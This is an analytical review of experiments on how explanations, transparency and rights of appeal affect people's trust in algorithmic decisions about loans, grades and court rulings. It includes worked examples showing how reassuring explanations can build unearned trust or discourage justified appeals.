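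A bank can't tell from its ordinary records whether explanations help its loan officers judge an algorithm's recommendations, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could instead add test files to the officers' work, some with a known mistake, such as another person's missed payment, and some without. It would then have to count both the mistakes the officers caught and the sound recommendations they rejected.

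## Whether transparency builds or erodes trust

Experiments have found that transparency can build trust or erode it, sometimes within the same study. Stoyanovich and colleagues left open the question of when transparency decreases trust. Loan officers who see hundreds of scores can gradually learn how often an algorithm is wrong, but an applicant usually sees one decision and has to judge the lender by the letter it sends.

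### Trust with and without trustworthiness

A lender can gain trust without becoming more trustworthy. Suppose the invented lender makes its refusal letters friendlier but changes nothing else. If applicants then trust it more, fewer of them will check their files, and the applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment is less likely to notice the error. At a lender that rarely makes mistakes, the same letters would mostly save people from making pointless complaints.

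Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, borrow a distinction between enforcing trust, where an organisation selects information to create a good impression, and empowering people, where it gives them everything relevant and lets them decide how far to trust it. People who are empowered in this way may well trust the organisation less. Rudin and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, expect readable models to cause distrust in some cases, because people can see whether the model deserves their trust.

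Unearned trust is easy to create. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) reviews several examples from experiments. People rated a system's random output as moderately accurate. Others were more satisfied with their news feed when they had controls that did nothing, and animations that only imitated transparency made people overconfident in a system even when it made mistakes.

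Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it, but people's behavior can suggest the opposite of what they say. People may borrow from a bank they distrust because nobody else will lend to them, or appeal a decision by a bank they trust because they have nothing to lose. In an experiment cited in Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), giving reasons for recommendations led people to accept more of them without increasing their trust in the system.

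*It seems smart but it acts stupid* measured the trust people expressed in an AI and the trust they showed in their behaviour as they used its advice to estimate prison sentences in 20 criminal cases. When the AI was accurate, expressed trust rose during the experiment, while behavioural trust held steady. Participants trusted accurate models more than inaccurate ones, and human-like explanations increased trust only in the accurate ones. It is encouraging that trust depended on accuracy, but participants had 20 cases in which to form an impression, while most applicants have only their own.

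### A lower grade than expected

Kizilcec's experiment grew out of a dispute in a large university class. Each teaching assistant had graded a different group of students, and some graded more harshly than others. The instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, which calmed the students. But they were upset again when the instructor announced the original grades along with the corrected ones.

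To test this pattern, Kizilcec used an online course in which students graded one another's essays. Students also graded their own essays, which showed what grade they expected. An algorithm combined the peers' grades, allowing for how harsh and accurate each grader was. Kizilcec analysed data from 103 students, who had been randomly assigned to see one of three versions of the results page. One group of 39 saw only their grade and a statement that it came from their peers. Another 34 also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for the graders' bias and accuracy. The other 30 read the same explanation and also saw each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

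On the same page, the students rated how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a grade as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the student's own.

| What students saw | Trust after a lower grade than expected | Trust after about the expected grade | Gap |
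|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| Grade, procedure and peers' original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

Describing the procedure closed the gap in trust between disappointed students and the rest, but the extra figures reopened it. The amount of information made no detectable difference on average across all students, so a study that ignored expectations would have missed the pattern.

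However, the gap closed partly because trust was lower among students who weren't disappointed. Those who read about the procedure had 0.48 points less trust than those who saw only their grade, while among disappointed students, reading about it was associated with 0.70 points more. Kizilcec concludes that transparency did not affect students who weren't disappointed, but the two differences are about equally uncertain. The published statistics imply groups of only about 15 to 20 students, which gives the rise of 0.70 a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 1.5. The fall of 0.95 among disappointed students who also saw the original grades is somewhat more certain, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.8.

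Kizilcec suggests that mainly the disappointed students would have read the explanation closely, because people pay little attention to how a system works until it surprises them. A procedure that seemed fair could then reconcile them to a bad grade, as research on procedural justice predicts. Seeing the original grades may have confused them or drawn their attention back to the result. Students who saw these grades did rate their understanding lower than those who read only about the procedure.

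The figures might also annoy people by showing that the algorithm lowered their grade. Suppose three peers give an essay 9, 8 and 7, and the algorithm lowers the average from 8 to 6 because these peers are lenient. A student who reads only about the procedure may assume that it helped them, while one who sees the figures learns that a simple average would have given them two more points. The second student has less trust but better grounds to ask how the algorithm determined that the peers were lenient.

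The successful explanation may have led some students to trust the procedure because it sounded fair and expert, rather than because they understood it. It presented the adjustment as a correction for bias, and Kizilcec thinks this framing may have been necessary. It also mentioned an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few students can have understood. The trust score is also flawed because one of its four questions is about understanding. If an explanation raised that answer by two points and changed nothing else, the score would rise by half a point.

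### When people can see the flaws

Springer and Whittaker tested transparency on people who could check the output against their own knowledge. Their program, the E-meter, rates how positively people write about their own experiences. It adds up weights for 600 words, which it learned from 6,249 short texts whose writers had also rated their moods. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured individual words to show whether they raised or lowered the rating.

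The colours made the program seem more accurate to some people and less accurate to others. Springer and Whittaker traced the difference to people's expectations. The colours helped those who had no idea how the program worked or found its rating puzzling. But people who already had a theory of how it worked, and thought it was working well, began to notice its flaws. For example, a program that weighs words one at a time might mark "miss" as negative in "I didn't miss the train". Someone who had assumed it took whole sentences into account would then see that it didn't.

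This finding agrees with Kizilcec's about people who get a surprising result, but suggests that transparency can reduce trust among those who were content. The loss of trust was reasonable, because it left people with a more accurate view of the E-meter. When the researchers tested the underlying model, it accounted for only a quarter of the variation in people's moods, and the E-meter's expected error was about 16 points on a scale of 100.

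Springer and Whittaker recommend paying more attention to when an explanation is needed. A lender could follow this advice by explaining only the decisions that surprise people. That would preserve its other customers' trust, but a borrower who pays too much interest because of an error in their records may not be surprised enough to ask for an explanation.

### What 90 studies show together

Atf and Lewis searched three databases for work on explainability and trust published between 2017 and 2024, and kept 90 studies from 1,305 results. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. About 4% of the variation in trust is therefore associated with explainability (the square of the correlation).

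The correlation is easier to picture as an experiment in which half the participants get an explanation. The difference between the two groups' average trust, in standard deviations, is then

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A correlation (r) of 0.20 is equivalent to a standardized mean difference (d) of about 0.4. If we randomly picked one person who received an explanation and one who didn't, the person who received it would have more trust about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

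Results varied a lot between studies, and Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation to real differences rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation in 95% of comparable studies would lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. A bank therefore can't tell from the average whether its own explanations would have a noticeable effect.

The studies also had little in common. Some were about data governance and others about screen design. Sixty measured trust with questionnaires, while 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, which don't naturally produce a correlation. Atf and Lewis counted both enforced and empowered trust as trust. They call the result moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite.

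Even a precise correlation wouldn't show that explanations cause trust. Careful organisations may both explain their systems and run them well, and people who already trust a system may be readier to say that they understand it. A bigger problem is that the correlation treats every rise in trust as a success. Suppose 100 people deal with a good lender and 100 with a bad one:

| Explanation | Trust the good lender | Trust the bad lender | Average |
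|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reassuring | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Revealing | 80 | 20 | 50 |

Only the revealing explanation helps people tell the two lenders apart, but a study that pooled the lenders would conclude that the reassuring explanation builds trust and the revealing one has no effect.

### Whether a chance to contest seems fair

A right to appeal might also earn trust by signalling that the organisation is willing to be corrected. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this in the loan experiment in which human oversight had no clear effect. Their 267 participants read about Kim, who was refused a bank loan for a house or a holiday. The descriptions varied in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm's result was uncertain, and whether Kim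 could appeal. One kind of appeal let Kim send new information to the original decision maker. In the other, a different person made a new decision using the information Kim had already given.

Participants rated the information Kim received and the bank's procedure separately. Explanations improved the ratings of the information and accounted for 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The right to appeal improved the ratings of the procedure and accounted for 14%, with no significant difference between the two kinds of appeal. The procedure mattered more to participants' overall judgement of fairness. On a seven-point scale, each extra point for the procedure went with a 0.87-point higher rating of overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for the information.

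These results support the hopes for contestability in the 2020 proposal, but participants don't seem to have judged whether the appeal would help Kim. Offering an appeal improved their ratings just as much when the bank gave no explanation, although a refusal is hard to argue against without knowing the reason for it. The appeal had by far its largest effect on a question about whether decisions could be corrected, which participants could answer just by noticing that an appeal existed.

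The appeal also didn't convince them that Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at an average of −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to send new information and −0.65 with a new human decision maker. Their ratings of Kim's influence over the result stayed negative too. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer.

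Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but that the difference shrank when litigants got a hearing and a decision they could understand.

Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether people accept political decisions more readily after learning about other people's experiences. An AI interviewer collected personal stories about policy issues, and participants could explore them next to predictions of how much support each policy would get. Among 181 people, this increased trust and made the decisions seem more legitimate, although every participant encountered decisions that went against their wishes. Policy suits this approach because any choice will disappoint somebody. But if a lender refuses an applicant because of a stranger's missed payment, the refusal is a mistake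 rather than the result of a fair disagreement, and hearing about other borrowers shouldn't make the applicant accept it.

### How much a good result matters

Kim never got the loan in that experiment, so it couldn't compare the effect of an appeal with the effect of getting the loan. An experiment by the psychologist Pfeuffer and others, with 929 participants, varied both the result and the level of transparency. It used three levels of transparency and four situations in which an AI allocated resources. Whether the result was favourable predicted trust, perceived fairness, acceptance and willingness to use the AI better than any other single factor. The study of online workers by Wang, Harper and Zhu supports this finding.

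Among students in Kizilcec's study who saw only their grade, those who got about what they expected had 1.16 points more trust than those who got less. Explaining the procedure raised disappointed students' trust by 0.70 points, or roughly 60% as much. The 1.16-point gap may misstate the effect of a good result, because the study did not assign students to be disappointed, and those who overrated their own essays may have been less trusting from the start.

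A lender that surveys all its customers will therefore mostly learn how many of them got what they wanted. If it approves more loans in the month it introduces new letters, trust may rise even if nobody reads them. To find out whether the letters work, it would have to send each refused applicant either the old or the new version at random.

### Explanations that lead to fewer appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin ran a larger test, which ResponseSource announced on 10 November 2026 in *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants got an explanation of how the AI worked, others got one of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got none. All the ratings in the table are on seven-point scales.

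| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The gains are large, but they start from a low base. With an explanation, confidence in the process was only just above the middle of the scale, emotional confidence was still below it, and people still leaned towards appealing. The explanation of the recommendation discouraged appeals slightly more than the general explanation did. This doesn't contradict Kizilcec, whose extra figures showed students their grade before the adjustment and may have suggested that a better result had been close, which reasons for a ruling need not do.

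Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks explanations help because they show that the court respects people's need to understand. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Such percentages are hard to interpret because the researchers could control who got an explanation but not how respected people felt. If the figure is roughly right, though, most of the gain in trust came from people feeling respected, which a court could achieve just as easily when its ruling was wrong.

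Fewer appeals can be good for the people who lose, because an appeal takes time and money, and someone who sees that the ruling was correct can save both. Respect is also worth having for its own sake. But some people who decide not to appeal would have won, and the experiment didn't compare correct rulings with mistaken ones.

Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, and every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds. Two explanations could then reduce appeals by the same number for very different reasons:

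| | All appeals | Appeals against wrong rulings | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation: 60% of everyone appeals | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Reassuring explanation: 44% of everyone appeals | 440 | 44 | 10% |
| Informative explanation: 40% of people with a correct ruling and 80% with a wrong one appeal | 440 | 80 | 18% |

A court that counted only appeals couldn't tell the two explanations apart, even though the reassuring one leaves 16 more mistakes uncorrected than no explanation would and the informative one gets 20 more corrected. The share of appeals that succeed would distinguish them, because it rises only if the explanation discourages hopeless appeals more than justified ones. A court could test whether it rises by giving explanations to a random half of the people it rules against.

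An explanation can legitimately reduce appeals if people accept correct decisions more readily than wrong ones. For that, the explanation must be true and specific enough for them to spot a mistake. If a lender gives only a general account of how carefully it tests its model, an applicant whose record wrongly includes a stranger's missed payment might feel respected and not appeal.

### The cost of admitting that AI was involved

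Everyone in the Dublin experiment knew that the court had used AI, so the results don't show how much knowing this reduced their trust. Learning that an algorithm was involved put people off in the field experiment on job recommendations. Springer and Whittaker also describe research in which Facebook users who thought their feed contained everything their friends posted were surprised, and sometimes angry, to see what an algorithm had left out.

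The strongest evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments about people and organisations that used AI in their work. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed their AI use less than those who didn't. Trust fell further when someone else exposed it. These experiments were mostly about people who use AI as a tool, such as professors and analysts, so the loss of trust may differ for an applicant who already assumes that banks use software.

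An organisation that cares only about its reputation might therefore keep quiet about using an algorithm. If disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 15, the organisation can expect to lose less trust by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three. This is partly why laws that require disclosure make sense. An applicant who doesn't know that an algorithm was involved can't ask for an explanation of it, so disclosure may be necessary for contesting the decision even though it lowers trust.

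Some people's trust in a system depends more on who built it than on how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in which the researchers Cech and Wagner worked with residents of Vienna's Aspern district on a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated detailed explanations of the data, the calculations and their limits, but the explanations hardly affected whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because they believed researchers had built it, not a company seeking profit.

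This is a sensible way to judge motives, and it takes much less effort than checking a formula. But it is little help in judging whether the calculation is right. It also puts a bank at a disadvantage, because applicants know it wants to make money, and a better explanation won't change that.

### When each effect appears

The evidence so far suggests these effects on people's trust or sense of fairness:

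| Situation | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A disappointing result, explained by a procedure that sounds fair | Trust recovers | Kizilcec and the Dublin court study |
| A disappointing result, with figures that draw attention back to it | Trust falls again | Kizilcec only, with a small sample |
| A puzzling result, with details of how the system works | Trust rises | Springer and Whittaker |
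| A result that seemed fine, with details that reveal flaws | Trust falls | Springer and Whittaker |
| A refusal with a right to appeal | The procedure seems fairer | Yurrita and colleagues, though an earlier study found no benefit |
| News that AI was involved | Trust falls | Schilke and Reimann, and the job recommendation experiment |

Most of these experiments gave participants a questionnaire immediately after a single decision, which in several cases was imaginary. A real refusal may keep someone from getting a home, and the applicant may have weeks to reread the letter and compare it with other people's. Trust could also change once the applicant appeals. Someone who sends proof that a missed payment on their record was a stranger's, and gets a standard reply, learns something about how the lender handles appeals that participants in these experiments had no chance to learn.
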